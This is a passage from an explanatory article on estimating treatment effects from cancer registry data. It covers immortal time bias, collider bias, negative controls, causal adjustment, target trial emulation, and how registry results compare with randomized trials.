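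The ProtecT trial supports this reading. It randomly assigned 1,643 men with localized prostate cancer to surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring. According to *Individual and Population Comparisons of Surgery and Radiotherapy Outcomes in Prostate Cancer*, 55 of the 553 men in the surgery group and 55 of the 545 in the radiotherapy group died, mostly of causes other than prostate cancer.

The size of a survival difference is weak evidence that selection didn't cause it. In the invented drug example, selection turned a 15-point harm into a 42-point advantage. *Prognostic Value of Local Treatment in Prostate Cancer Patients*, a SEER study, grants that fitter men are more likely to have local treatment, but cites earlier SEER studies to argue that this could not by itself account for so strong an association.

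### What the records leave out

Researchers who ask SEER for its radiotherapy and chemotherapy data must first acknowledge in writing that the data do not support comparing outcomes by treatment received. This is partly because the registries don't capture much of what decides treatment, including patients' preferences, their other illnesses, their doctors' recommendations and how far patients live from a clinic.

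- **Performance status.** This is a doctor's rating of how well a patient copes with daily life, and SEER does not have it.
- **Laboratory values.** *Prognostic Models for Patients With Gleason Score 9 Prostate Cancer* lists haemoglobin and repeated measurements of PSA, the blood marker doctors use to follow the disease. Linking SEER to Medicare doesn't fill the gap, since laboratory results are incomplete there too, as *Effects of Metformin on Cancer Survival* notes.
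- **Specific drugs.** SEER's chemotherapy field has only two values, "yes" and "no/unknown". In the linked Medicare data, *Concurrent Androgen Deprivation Therapy for Prostate Cancer Improves Survival* found incomplete information on the dose and duration of hormone therapy, and had no data on newer hormone drugs that patients take as tablets.
- **Treatment intent.** Hormone therapy after an operation may be a planned precaution or a response to a relapse. *Hormonal Therapy Patterns in Older Men with Prostate Cancer* left out all men who had had their prostate removed, because the linked data cannot reliably separate the two.

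The treatment fields also have errors. *Comparison of SEER Treatment Data With Medicare Claims* (Noone, Lund and colleagues, 2016) checked the records of 433,415 patients against their insurance claims. SEER had recorded 80% of the radiotherapy that appeared in the claims, 69% of the hormone therapy and 68% of the chemotherapy. When SEER recorded a treatment, the patient had nearly always received it.

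SEER's "no/unknown" group therefore contains treated people. Suppose chemotherapy raises survival from 40% to 60%, and 300 of 1,000 patients receive it. If SEER misses 32% of them at random, the group without recorded chemotherapy will include 96 treated patients and its survival will be 42%, which shrinks the apparent benefit from 20 points to 18. In practice, SEER misses chemotherapy more often in older patients. It caught 74% of chemotherapy in patients aged 65 to 69 but 47% in those aged 85 and over, so the patients it lists as treated are younger on average than treated patients as a whole. Unless the analyst adjusts for age, this makes chemotherapy look better.

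### Immortal time

Timing can create a difference in survival between groups that were equally ill and equally fit at diagnosis. Suppose 1,000 people are diagnosed with a cancer, and a therapy that has no effect cannot start until month six. By then 200 of them have died. Half of the other 800 get the therapy, and half of each group die by year five. If the registry counts the 200 early deaths as untreated, five-year survival is 50% with the therapy and 33% without it.

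| | Had the therapy | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, counted from diagnosis | 400 | 600 |
| Patients, counted from month six | 400 | 400 |
| Alive at year five | 200 | 200 |
| Survival from diagnosis | 50% | 33% |
| Survival from month six | 50% | 50% |

All 200 early deaths lower the untreated group's survival rate, because patients had to live to month six to get the therapy. Epidemiologists call the treated patients' first six months immortal time, and the resulting error immortal time bias. On the causal graph, being alive at month six has arrows to both the therapy and being alive at year five, so it acts as a confounder. Adjusting for characteristics at diagnosis would not remove the bias here, since the patients who died early need not have differed from the rest in any recorded way.

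Pilleron, Maringe and colleagues (2023), in *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups*, simulated patients with advanced colon cancer whose surgery had no effect on survival. When they grouped patients by whether they eventually had the operation, it appeared to raise one-year survival by 9 to 32 percentage points. The bias was largest when deaths came early and surgery came late, which is common in old age.

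Among English patients aged 50 to 74 whose colon cancer had spread to other organs, 36% died within six months of diagnosis. The choice of method greatly changed the apparent benefit of surgery.

| Method (ages 50 to 74) | One-year survival with surgery | Without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count surgical patients as treated from diagnosis | 72% | 33% | 39 points |
| Count them as untreated until the operation | 69% | 37% | 32 points |
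| Imitate a trial that assigns treatment at diagnosis | 54% | 38% | 17 points |
| Include only people alive at six months | 84% | 70% | 14 points |

Immortal time bias explains only part of the drop from 39 points to 17, because the methods also estimate different effects. The imitated trial estimates the effect of planning surgery at diagnosis, so it includes people who die before they can have it. Even 17 points may be too high, since Pilleron and colleagues had no information on patients' fitness.

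A reader can often spot the bias without reanalysing the data. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* repeats a test that Lévesque and colleagues published in 2010. One question in the test is whether the researchers determined treatment status after follow-up had started.

Measuring survival from diagnosis can also mislead, because some people are diagnosed earlier in the disease than others. In *Cancer Survival Rates Are Misleading*, Downey (2026) simulated 10,000 tumours that spread at the same rate whether or not doctors found and treated them. Five-year survival was 95% for tumours found before they had spread, 72% for those that had spread nearby and 17% for those that had spread to distant organs. The corresponding SEER figures for colon and rectal cancer are 91%, 74% and 16%.

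In the simulation, an earlier diagnosis only means that survival is measured from an earlier date. The simulation still matches the real figures, so survival rates by stage cannot rule out a useless treatment. The match is no evidence that treatment fails, because Downey chose the model's settings to produce it and had more settings than figures to match. Screening adds to the difficulty because it tends to find slow-growing tumours, which are detectable for longer before they cause symptoms. If scans found most of the lung tumours that surgeons removed, while most of those treated with radiotherapy were found through symptoms, surgery would look better for that reason alone.

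### Adjusting for something the treatment causes

The biases so far come from leaving something out, but an analyst can also adjust for too much. The *OpenSAFELY* model of COVID-19 deaths (Williamson, Walker and colleagues, 2020) seemed to show a benefit from smoking. The researchers investigated this by changing which characteristics they adjusted for.

| Adjusted for | Hazard ratio, current smokers against people who never smoked |
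|---|---|
| Age and sex | 1.14 (1.05 to 1.23) |
| Age, sex and chronic respiratory disease | 0.98 (0.90 to 1.06) |
| All recorded characteristics | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.97) |
| Age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity | 1.07 (0.98 to 1.18) |

Adjusting for lung disease accounts for most of the change. Lung disease is a mediator on the causal graph, a step on the path from smoking to death, so adjusting for it hides any harm that smoking does along that path.

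Hiding some of the harm would bring the hazard ratio closer to 1, but it would not by itself make smoking look protective. Van Geloven and colleagues describe another mechanism that could. If an inherited fault causes lung disease and also makes COVID-19 more deadly, then lung disease is a collider, a variable with two causes in the graph, in this case smoking and the fault. Adjusting for a collider creates an association between its causes.

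In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 smokers and 100 of 1,000 non-smokers have the fault, and all of them get lung disease. Smoking gives lung disease to another 300 smokers. COVID-19 kills 20% of people with the fault and 2% of everyone else, whether or not they have lung disease, so 38 people die in each group and smoking makes no difference. But among people with lung disease, 26 of the 400 smokers die (6.5%), compared with 20 of the 100 non-smokers (20%). Smoking looks strongly protective here because all the non-smokers with lung disease have the fault, compared with a quarter of the smokers.

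Williamson and colleagues concluded that any extra risk from current smoking was probably small. A later English cohort study, *Association between smoking, e-cigarette use and severe COVID-19*, found that people who smoked five years earlier had a higher risk of dying of COVID-19 but a lower risk of being hospitalised with it. Smoking status from five years earlier may be a better guide to deaths if people tend to quit when they fall ill.

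The way people get into a dataset can also cause collider bias. Van Geloven and colleagues imagine a COVID-19 app that attracts people who exercise little and people who have symptoms. Users who exercise a lot are then more likely to have symptoms than other users, so exercise appears to raise the risk of infection among users. The same could happen in a registry that covers only certain hospitals. If patients come to those hospitals either for an operation or because they are very ill, those who don't have an operation will be unusually ill, and surgery will look better than it is.

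### Precise estimates of the wrong number

A confidence interval accounts for chance differences between samples of patients, but not for bias. Adding patients narrows the interval, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, but leaves the bias the same size. In the immortal time example, the useless therapy appears to add 17 percentage points to five-year survival. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 23 points with 1,000 patients, and from 16 to 17 with 100,000. Both intervals exclude the true effect, which is zero, and the larger study would be more convincing even though it is just as biased.

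The interval for smokers, 0.82 to 0.97, is narrow because it is based on so many records. It excludes 1, but the estimate inside it is not the effect of smoking. ProtecT's interval for overall deaths after surgery compared with radiotherapy was much wider, from 0.77 to 1.44, but because treatment was randomly assigned, it is an interval around the effect of being assigned one treatment instead of the other.

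### Outcomes the treatment cannot affect

Analysts can look for bias by repeating the analysis with a negative control, an outcome that the treatment could not plausibly change. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* gives the example of a COVID-19 vaccine study in US veterans. A vaccine cannot prevent infection in the first ten days, so a method that finds a difference in infections during that time must be biased.

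*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a negative control outcome. The treatment must not affect it, and whatever biases the main comparison must also bias the comparison of this outcome. For the woman with the lung tumour, an analyst might compare accidental deaths after surgery and after radiotherapy. Fitter people may be less likely to die after a fall, so fewer accidental deaths among surgical patients would suggest that some of their survival advantage comes from fitness.

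Comparing accidental deaths between the groups would also reveal immortal time bias, since a patient who died in a car crash in month two could not have started a therapy in month six. But it would not reveal the problem with hormone therapy. An aggressive prostate tumour makes a man more likely to die of cancer but no more likely to die in an accident, so accidental deaths could be equal in both groups while the hazard ratio for prostate cancer death was still badly wrong.

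*Negative-Control Calibration and E-Value Bounding of Cancer-Survivor Mortality Contrasts* (2026) compared cancer survivors with people who had never had cancer, and found that survivors died in accidents at 1.78 times the rate. The paper attributes this to frailty or to survivors' closer contact with doctors, on the grounds that cancer cannot cause accidents. That premise is debatable, because some chemotherapy damages the nerves in the feet, which makes falls more likely. There were only 199 accidental deaths, and the confidence interval, 0.89 to 3.54, includes 1, which would mean no difference.

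Finding no difference in a control outcome doesn't show that a study is free of bias. There may be too few events to detect a difference, or two biases may cancel out. According to *Negative controls*, a difference can also come from a source other than confounding, such as measurement error. How informative the comparison is depends on whether the control outcome shares the main outcome's biases, which no one can test directly. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% gave a reason for assuming shared biases.

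## Working out the effect of a treatment from observational records

A negative control can reveal that a comparison is biased, but it cannot show the treatment's true effect. To find the effect, the analyst combines the records with assumptions about what causes what, usually drawn as a causal graph. Many structural causal models may share that graph and reproduce the records exactly, so the analyst checks whether the effect is the same in all of them. If it is, the graph and the records identify the effect. Otherwise, the analyst cannot calculate it from those records without a further assumption.

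### Adjusting for recorded confounders

On a causal graph, several paths can connect a treatment to survival. A path that follows the arrows forward from the treatment carries its effect. Pearl calls a path that begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment a back-door path, and it carries none of that effect. In the invented drug example, one back-door path runs from the drug back to hypertension, then to the hidden resistance, and on to survival.

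A set of recorded variables satisfies the back-door criterion if it blocks every back-door path and includes nothing that the treatment affects. Adjusting for a variable blocks a path that runs through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path, in which case adjusting opens the path.

In the drug example, hypertension alone satisfies the criterion because adjusting for one variable on the path is enough. Didelez's *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology* gives a similar graph with two variables on the back-door path, where adjusting for either one removes the confounding.

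For any set z that satisfies the criterion, the adjustment formula gives the effect of the treatment:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

The analyst finds the survival of people who had treatment x within each group z, then averages the results, weighting each group by its share of all patients. For the drug, the groups are patients with and without hypertension.

| | Share of all patients | Survival on the drug | Survival without it |
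|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| No hypertension | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

If everyone took the drug, survival would be 0.2375 × 100% + 0.7625 × 1.6%, or 25%. If nobody took it, survival would be 0.2375 × 70% + 0.7625 × 30.7%, or 40%. These are the true survival rates, and calculating them required only the records and the graph.

The misleading 74% and 32% are averages of the same four survival figures that the formula uses, but with different weights. Patients with hypertension make up 74% of the people who took the drug and 3% of those who did not. A raw comparison uses those shares as weights, whereas the formula uses the same mix of patients for both treatments.

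### When the confounder is missing from the records

Suppose the registry did not record blood pressure and held only the totals for the drug (2,150 of 2,900 users alive, and 2,270 of 7,100 non-users). The true model fits these totals, but so does another model that Bareinboim and colleagues construct, in which the drug has no effect. In that model, 4,420 patients would live and 5,580 would die with or without the drug. Doctors give it to 2,150 of the patients who would live and 750 of those who would die.

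| | True model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival among people who took the drug | 74% | 74% |
| Survival among people who did not | 32% | 32% |
| Survival if everyone took it | 25% | 44% |
| Survival if nobody took it | 40% | 44% |

The totals set some limits on the drug's effect. If everyone took the drug, the 2,150 users who lived would still live and the 750 who died would still die, but any number of the other 7,100 might live. Survival could therefore be anywhere from 21.5% to 92.5%. The same reasoning puts survival without the drug between 22.7% and 51.7%. So the drug's effect could be anything from about 30 more deaths per hundred patients to about 70 fewer. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, a range calculated this way always includes zero.

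The rival model fits the records even if they include hypertension, because it assumes that some hidden factor influences both prescribing and survival among patients with the same blood pressure. The analyst's graph rules out such a factor because it has no dashed arrow between the drug and survival. The 25% and 40% figures depend on the analyst being right to omit that arrow, which cannot be confirmed from the registry.

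### A prediction under intervention for one patient

The adjustment formula gives an average over everybody, but the woman with the lung tumour wants a figure for people like her. If c stands for what her doctor knows about her, the formula becomes

P(y | do(x), c) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, c) × P(z | c)

This is a prediction under intervention. It averages only over patients who share her characteristics c, and z contains the other variables needed to block the back-door paths.

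In her case, c is age and stage, and z might be fitness. Suppose a hospital group had recorded the fitness of 1,000 past patients of her age and stage (the figures are again invented).

| | Alive at five years after surgery | Alive at five years after radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | 480 of 600 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Frail | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| All | 560 of 800 (70%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |

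A registry that didn't record fitness would contain only the bottom row. Of the 1,000 patients, 65% were fit, so the formula gives 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 40% = 66% for surgery and 53% for radiotherapy. Adjusting for fitness cuts surgery's advantage from 25 percentage points to 13.

If the doctor also knows whether she is fit, fitness becomes part of c and the answer comes from a single row. A fit woman gains 20 points from surgery, while a frail woman gains nothing and might prefer to avoid an operation. The 13-point figure is still correct for a woman whose fitness nobody has assessed.

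### The assumptions, and which of them data can check

Epidemiologists usually write Y(x) instead of do(x), where Y(x) is the outcome a person would have under treatment x, and they state three assumptions behind the adjustment formula.

Consistency means that the outcome of a person who had a treatment is the same as if someone had assigned it to her. It requires a clear definition of the treatment. Didelez gives "former smoker" as a label that fails, since a trial would have to randomize people's pasts, and the label covers both people who quit after a month and those who quit after decades. "Surgery" can also be too vague if one patient lost a small wedge of lung and another a whole lobe.

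No unmeasured confounding means that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how well they would do on either option. This assumption fails in the registry studies of hormone therapy if doctors consider how aggressive a tumour is when choosing treatment and the registry does not record it.

Positivity is the condition that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. If doctors had given the drug to every patient with hypertension, there would be no untreated group from which to calculate the 70% in the table, and the formula could not be used.

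*Causal thinking for decision making on EHR* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2023) describes positivity as the only one of the assumptions that can be tested with data. Analysts check it by looking for types of patients who nearly all received the same treatment. Negative controls can cast doubt on the claim of no unmeasured confounding but cannot confirm it.

Trying to meet one assumption can make another harder to meet. Adjusting for more characteristics makes it less likely that a confounder is missing, but it also divides the patients into smaller groups. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million kinds of patient, and for many of those kinds, the records will include nobody who had one of the treatments. A statistical model can fill these gaps only by extrapolating from other patients. Even in the small fitness table, the 60% for fit patients who had radiotherapy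 comes from only 50 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%.

### Do-calculus and other routes to an effect

Records can sometimes identify an effect even when no set of variables satisfies the back-door criterion. Pearl's do-calculus, published in 1995, consists of three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do(x). Each rule applies only when the graph meets a certain condition. If the analyst can use the rules to remove every "do", they can calculate the remaining expression from the records.

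- An analyst may drop an observation if, once the treatment is set, it gives no further information about the outcome.
- An analyst may replace "we gave the treatment" with "we saw that the patient had the treatment" if nothing except the treatment's own effect links it to the outcome.
- An analyst may drop an action that has no effect on the outcome.

The adjustment formula follows in three steps. The analyst first splits survival under do(drug) into patients with and without hypertension. Giving people the drug does not change who has hypertension in this example, so by the third rule the analyst can weight the two groups by their ordinary shares of the population. Among patients with the same hypertension status, no back-door path remains open, so by the second rule the analyst can use the recorded survival of those who took the drug.

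The rules of do-calculus are complete: if a graph and the records identify an effect, some sequence of the rules will find it. Intuition is less reliable. Pearl has described trying all his usual shortcuts on a small graph called the napkin without finding the effect, until Bareinboim suggested do-calculus.

Three other routes can get around a confounder that is missing from the records, each at the price of different assumptions.

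The front-door method uses a recorded step between treatment and outcome. For example, hormone therapy lowers testosterone, which slows prostate cancer. The analyst estimates how the therapy changes testosterone, then how testosterone affects deaths among men with the same therapy status, and combines the two. This works if the therapy affects deaths only through testosterone and no unrecorded factor influences both testosterone and either the therapy or deaths. It would fail if the therapy also caused deaths by damaging the heart.

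An instrumental variable is something that changes which treatment people get but has no other connection to their outcome. Random assignment in a trial is the ideal example. In health records, the distance to a surgical centre might serve instead. Suppose that among patients who live near a centre, 60% have surgery and 62% survive five years, while among those who live far away, 40% have surgery and 60% survive five years. If distance is connected to survival only through surgery, the 20 extra operations per hundred patients lead to two more five-year survivors, or ten per hundred operations. The assumption fails if people in remote areas are poorer or reach emergency care later. Unless surgery has the same effect on everyone, the result also applies only to patients whose treatment depended on where they lived.

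The proxy approach uses recorded variables that carry information about the hidden confounder. For example, an analyst who lacks a measure of fitness might have records of walking aids and home visits. According to Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, this approach can recover the effect if the analyst knows how the proxies relate to the confounder, or if there are at least two proxies that together carry enough information about it. The analyst cannot confirm from the records that these conditions hold.

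### Imitating a trial

A badly designed study can give wrong results even with a correct adjustment set. Target trial emulation means writing the protocol of the trial one would like to run, then imitating it step by step in observational data. *Improving the design of observational studies in orthopaedics* (2026) recommends setting out the trial and its imitation side by side under seven headings. The protocol for the woman's choice might look like this.

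| | The trial | The imitation in a registry |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Early lung tumour, no earlier treatment for it, fit enough for either option | The same, judged only from information available at diagnosis |
| Strategies | Surgery within six months, or radiotherapy within six months | The same |
| Assignment | Random | Doctors and patients chose, so the analyst adjusts for recorded confounders |
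| Start and end of follow-up | From randomization to death or five years | From diagnosis to death, loss of contact or five years |
| Outcome | Death from any cause | The same, from the registry's date of death |
| Comparison | Five-year survival under the two strategies | The same |
| Analysis | Compare the two groups | Compare them after adjustment and weighting |

Writing this down already exposes a problem, because the registry does not record whether a patient was fit enough for either option.

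The start of follow-up, or time zero, causes the most trouble. In a trial, investigators check eligibility, assign treatment and start the clock at almost the same time. Records have no such moment, so the analyst has to choose one. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, trace two common biases, immortal time bias and prevalent user bias, to poor choices. Prevalent user bias arises when a study includes people who were already taking the treatment. Those who had died or been harmed early on are missing, so the treatment looks safer than it is. The remedy is to compare people who start the treatment with people who don't. In one reanalysis, this changed hormone replacement therapy's apparent protection against heart disease into an increased risk, as a trial had found.

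Didelez describes a similar error in studies of colonoscopy. The studies counted people as screened if they had attended in the past, and excluded anyone already diagnosed with bowel cancer. Past screening had found many of the hidden cancers among people who attended, so those people were excluded, while people with hidden cancers who had never attended stayed in. This made colonoscopy look more effective than it is.

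Another difficulty with the protocol in the table is that nobody knows on the day of diagnosis who will have surgery within six months. One solution is to copy patients. In the earlier immortal-time example, 200 of 1,000 patients died before month six, half of the rest then started a useless therapy, and half of each group lived to year five.

1. The analyst copies all 1,000 patients into both arms at diagnosis, so the 200 early deaths count in both.
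2. At month six, the analyst censors the copies whose treatment doesn't match their arm. Each arm loses 400 of its 800 survivors.
3. The analyst counts each remaining survivor twice, to stand in for someone censored.

Each arm now has 400 of 1,000 patients alive at year five, or 40%, which correctly shows that the therapy has no effect. Counting patients this way is a form of inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to patients who were less likely to remain in their arm. The weights are right only if the records include every factor that affects both who starts the therapy and who survives.

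Another solution is to imitate a series of trials, one starting each week. Each trial compares eligible patients who have surgery that week with those who do not.

Trials had found that albumin, a protein given in fluids to patients with sepsis, made no difference to deaths on average. Doutreligne and colleagues imitated such trials using observational records. When they counted patients as treated if they got albumin within 72 hours instead of 24, immortal time bias made it seem to save lives.

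Emulation can remove immortal time bias, prevalent user bias and the selection of patients by what happened to them after time zero, but it does not remove confounding or errors in the records. In the invented hormone therapy example, confounding would make the therapy look harmful even in an emulation with perfect timing. Comparing two active treatments can reduce confounding of this kind, since doctors have judged both groups to need treatment. It would not solve the woman's problem, because fitness affects which of the two treatments a patient gets.

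Some epidemiologists object that the method restricts research to questions a trial could answer. Nobody can randomize people to a birth weight, for example. Didelez replies that researchers can ask about interventions that would change birth weight, such as support during pregnancy. The objection hardly applies to surgery or drugs, because doctors can assign them.

Readers can judge an emulation only if they know how the researchers did it. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* (2023), a review of 200 such studies, found that many left out necessary information. *Transparent reporting of observational studies emulating a target trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025) introduced a 21-item reporting guideline called TARGET. Researchers must specify each part of the target trial and explain how they imitated it in the data, and the guideline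 encourages them to state their causal assumptions and report sensitivity analyses. PLOS Medicine now asks for it in new submissions. TARGET covers only reporting, so a study can follow every item and still lack data on a crucial confounder.

### How strong a missing confounder would have to be

Analysts cannot prove that no confounder is missing, but they can calculate how strong a missing one would have to be to change their conclusion. Epidemiologists call this a sensitivity analysis.

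An unrecorded trait could contribute to the registry's 25-point advantage for surgery. If the trait adds the same number of points to five-year survival whichever treatment a patient has, the false advantage it creates is that number multiplied by the difference between the shares of surgical and radiotherapy patients who have it.

| Difference in how common the trait is | Points it must add to survival to explain the whole advantage |
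|---|---|
| 100 points | 25 |
| 75 points | 33 |
| 50 points | 50 |
| 25 points | 100 |

A trait could not explain all of surgery's 25-point survival advantage if its share differed by less than 25 points between the two treatment groups, however much the trait mattered. In the fitness table, 75% of surgical patients and 25% of radiotherapy patients were fit, so fitness would have to add 50 points to survival to explain the whole advantage. It adds only 40 points after surgery and 20 after radiotherapy, and accounts for 12 of the 25 points.

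In the drug example, hypertension can explain the entire 42-point survival advantage of people who took the drug. The share of people with hypertension differs by 70 percentage points between those who took the drug and those who did not, so hypertension would have to be associated with a survival rate 60 points higher to account for the advantage. The difference is 98 points among people who took the drug and 39 points among those who did not. Together, the uneven shares and these survival differences create a false advantage of 57 points, enough to make a harmful drug look beneficial.

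Many papers reduce the calculation to a single number, the E-value. If R is the ratio of the two survival rates, the E-value is R + √(R × (R − 1)). For surgery, R is 70/45, or 1.56, and the E-value is about 2.5. A missing trait that was 2.5 times as common among surgical patients and multiplied survival by 2.5 could be just strong enough to explain the advantage. If the trait were less strongly linked to surgery, it would need a larger effect on survival, and vice versa.

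The analyst cannot learn from either calculation whether such a trait exists. That takes outside knowledge, such as data from a hospital that records fitness. Without it, a large E-value gives little reassurance about a registry that leaves out so much.

### Agreement between hospitals

Shahin and colleagues proved that finding the same pattern at several hospitals cannot establish that the biology is the same. Researchers also commonly repeat an analysis at several hospitals to support a claim. Practice varies between hospitals but biology should not, so a pattern that holds everywhere may seem biological. However, the records reflect doctors' decisions as well as patients' bodies. For most common laboratory tests, for example, whether and when a doctor ordered the test predicts three-year survival, regardless of the result.

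In an invented example, a computer flags patients at two hospitals as high-risk for sepsis. At both hospitals, the flag is wrong for 10% of patients, sepsis kills 80% of the patients who have it, and 20% of the others die. The only difference is that sepsis is more common at hospital B.

| Per 100 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Have sepsis | 30 | 70 |
| Flagged | 34 | 66 |
| Flagged and have sepsis | 27 | 63 |
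| Flagged and died | 23 (68%) | 51 (77%) |

Flagged patients die more often at hospital B, by 9.6 percentage points before rounding, because more of them really have sepsis. But the same records could arise if the flag were always right and patients with the same illness were 9.6 points more likely to die at hospital B than at hospital A. Moving a septic patient from A to B would not change the risk of death in the first case but would raise it in the second. About 340 flagged patients per hospital would usually be enough to detect the gap, but even millions would not be enough to tell which explanation is correct.

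If the biology were the same at both hospitals and the flag captured everything relevant about the patients, flagged patients would die at the same rate at both. A reliable gap in death rates therefore shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Equal rates would not prove that both are true. Suppose half the flagged patients have a hidden trait that raises their risk by ten points at hospital A and lowers it by ten at hospital B, and the reverse is true of the other half. The average death rates would match even though the same illness had different consequences at the two hospitals. Such exact cancellation is unlikely, so equal rates are still some evidence of shared biology.

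A sensitivity analysis can put a limit on the gap that shared biology could produce. If the flag's error rate were 2%, the limit would be 2.9 points, and at 5% it would be 7.5 points. Shared biology could explain a gap of 9.6 points only if the flag were wrong at least 6.3% of the time. A study that checked the flag against expert diagnoses could measure its error rate.

Better measurement can reveal the treatment's effect under further assumptions. Both hospitals could give every patient a test that fully captures the part of their illness that affects the outcome. Alternatively, they could give everyone two imperfect tests whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the outcome. This works if patients either have the illness or don't, each test is equally accurate at both hospitals, and the illness is more common at one of them. Assumptions about a test's accuracy can be supported by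 laboratory studies and are easier to check than assumptions about how each hospital treats its patients.

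## How registry results compare with randomized trials

An analyst cannot use a registry alone to confirm the assumptions behind an estimate, but can compare the estimate with the result of a randomized trial on the same question. Two research teams have done this on a large scale for cancer treatments.

### Two large comparisons in cancer

Soni, Hartman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Population-Based Observational Studies With Randomized Trials in Oncology*, searched for studies published between 2000 and 2016 that used SEER, SEER linked to Medicare, or the NCDB to compare survival after two cancer treatments. They matched 350 of these comparisons to 121 randomized trials. In 40% of the pairs, the registry study and the trial reached the same conclusion, meaning that both found significantly longer survival with the same treatment or neither found a significant difference. Unrelated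 studies would have agreed about 37% of the time. In the 165 pairs where both studies gave a hazard ratio for overall survival, the concordance correlation between the hazard ratios was 0.083. This measure is 1 if the two hazard ratios in every pair are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

Registry studies reported a significant difference in survival 68% of the time, compared with 31% for trials. The registry studies were also more likely to find longer survival from adding surgery than from adding radiotherapy or drugs, but the trials showed no such pattern. We would expect this difference if surgeons choose fitter patients.

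Soni and colleagues looked for features of a study that improved agreement. In 238 pairs, the populations matched well and the registry study had adjusted for age and extent of disease and used at least one more advanced method, but agreement was still 40%. No statistical method or type of cancer predicted agreement. The one strong predictor was the registry study's conclusion. Studies that found no difference agreed with their trials much more often, which is unsurprising when most trials find no difference. However, only six of the matched studies combined propensity scores (estimates of each patient's chance of getting the treatment), instrumental variables and sensitivity analyses, so this was a weak test of the best methods.

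Journals may prefer studies that find a difference, which could explain part of the gap between 68% and 31%. Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, avoided this problem by running the registry analyses themselves. For each of 141 trials cited in US treatment guidelines, they selected NCDB patients who met the trial's entry criteria as far as the records allowed. The trials had 85,118 patients and the registry analyses had 1.3 million. They analysed each comparison in three ways.

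| | No adjustment | Adjusted for recorded characteristics | Inverse probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the trials' hazard ratios | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Hazard ratio inside the trial's 95% confidence interval | 56% | 70% | 64% |
| Same conclusion about significance | 41% | 46% | 45% |
| Significant difference in the registry when the trial found none (92 trials) | 67% | 62% | 64% |
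| Same treatment significantly better in both, when the trial found a difference (49 trials) | 57% | 61% | 61% |

Adjustment slightly improved agreement with the trials. Like SEER, the NCDB lacks performance status, laboratory values and the names of drugs. The registry analyses also counted survival from diagnosis, which can cause immortal time bias when one group has a longer course of treatment. Agreement was no worse for trials with such a difference in treatment length, but this was only an indirect check for the bias.

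### What the measures of agreement show

Two studies can find the same effect and still seem to disagree if we compare only whether their results are significant. Suppose a treatment lowers the death rate by 10%, the patients are split evenly between two treatments, and half of them die during follow-up. A trial with 396 patients, the median size in Kumar and colleagues' set, might give a hazard ratio of 0.90 with an interval from 0.68 to 1.19, which is not significant. A registry analysis with 6,543 patients, also the median, might give the same hazard ratio with an interval from 0.84 to 0.96, which is significant.

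Sample size explains only some of the disagreement between registry studies and trials. Among the registry studies that disagreed with their trials and gave a hazard ratio, Soni and colleagues found that only 34% had one between 0.8 and 1.2, so most of the effects were larger than sample size alone would explain.

Checking whether the registry's hazard ratio falls inside the trial's confidence interval avoids the problem of significance, but a wide interval can include very different results. The small trial in the example would count as agreeing with a registry that showed a 30% lower death rate and with one that showed a 15% higher rate.

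If a large registry analysis estimated exactly the same effect as each trial, its hazard ratio would fall inside the trial's interval about 94% of the time. A hazard ratio of 1 would fall inside the interval of nearly every trial that found no significant difference, and 92 of the 141 trials in Kumar and colleagues' set (65%) found none. Their registry hazard ratios fell inside the interval for 56% to 70% of trials, so by this measure the registry analyses did about as well as assuming that no treatment makes any difference.

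A high correlation is harder to get by guessing, because the registry has to show larger benefits where the trials do. A correlation of 0.26 means the registry results account for about 7% of the variation in the trial results. Even a perfect registry would have a correlation below 1, because chance errors in small trials lower it. Kumar and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which ignores a constant bias. If every registry analysis made the newer treatment look 20% better than it did in the trial, the Pearson correlation could still be 1, but Soni and colleagues' concordance correlation would fall.

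Averages can hide errors in opposite directions. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (2021) combined 29 reviews of drug studies and found that the typical observational estimate was close to the trial estimate, at 0.92 times its size, but 43% of the individual comparisons differed by an amount the paper classed as extreme.

### Emulated trials

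Neither Soni's nor Kumar's team required the registry analyses to imitate a trial step by step, with a clear time zero. In *Estimates of Overall Survival in Patients With Cancer Receiving Different Treatment Regimens*, Petito, García-Albéniz and colleagues (2020) did this for two drugs in SEER-Medicare. They copied patients into both arms and weighted them, as in the immortal-time example. For comparison, they ran a simple analysis that counted anyone who ever started the drug as treated from the beginning.

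| Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) | Trial, older patients | Emulation | Simple analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorouracil after surgery for stage II colorectal cancer | 1.02 (0.70–1.48) | 0.95 (0.85–1.04) | 1.14 (0.95–1.36) |
| Erlotinib added to gemcitabine for advanced pancreatic cancer | 0.96 (0.74–1.24) | 1.04 (0.86–1.42) | 0.68 (0.54–0.87) |

In the simple analysis, erlotinib seemed to cut the death rate by a third, probably because of immortal time bias. The emulation removed this apparent benefit. Adjusting for recorded characteristics changed the emulation's result only modestly, so most of the correction came from getting the timing right.

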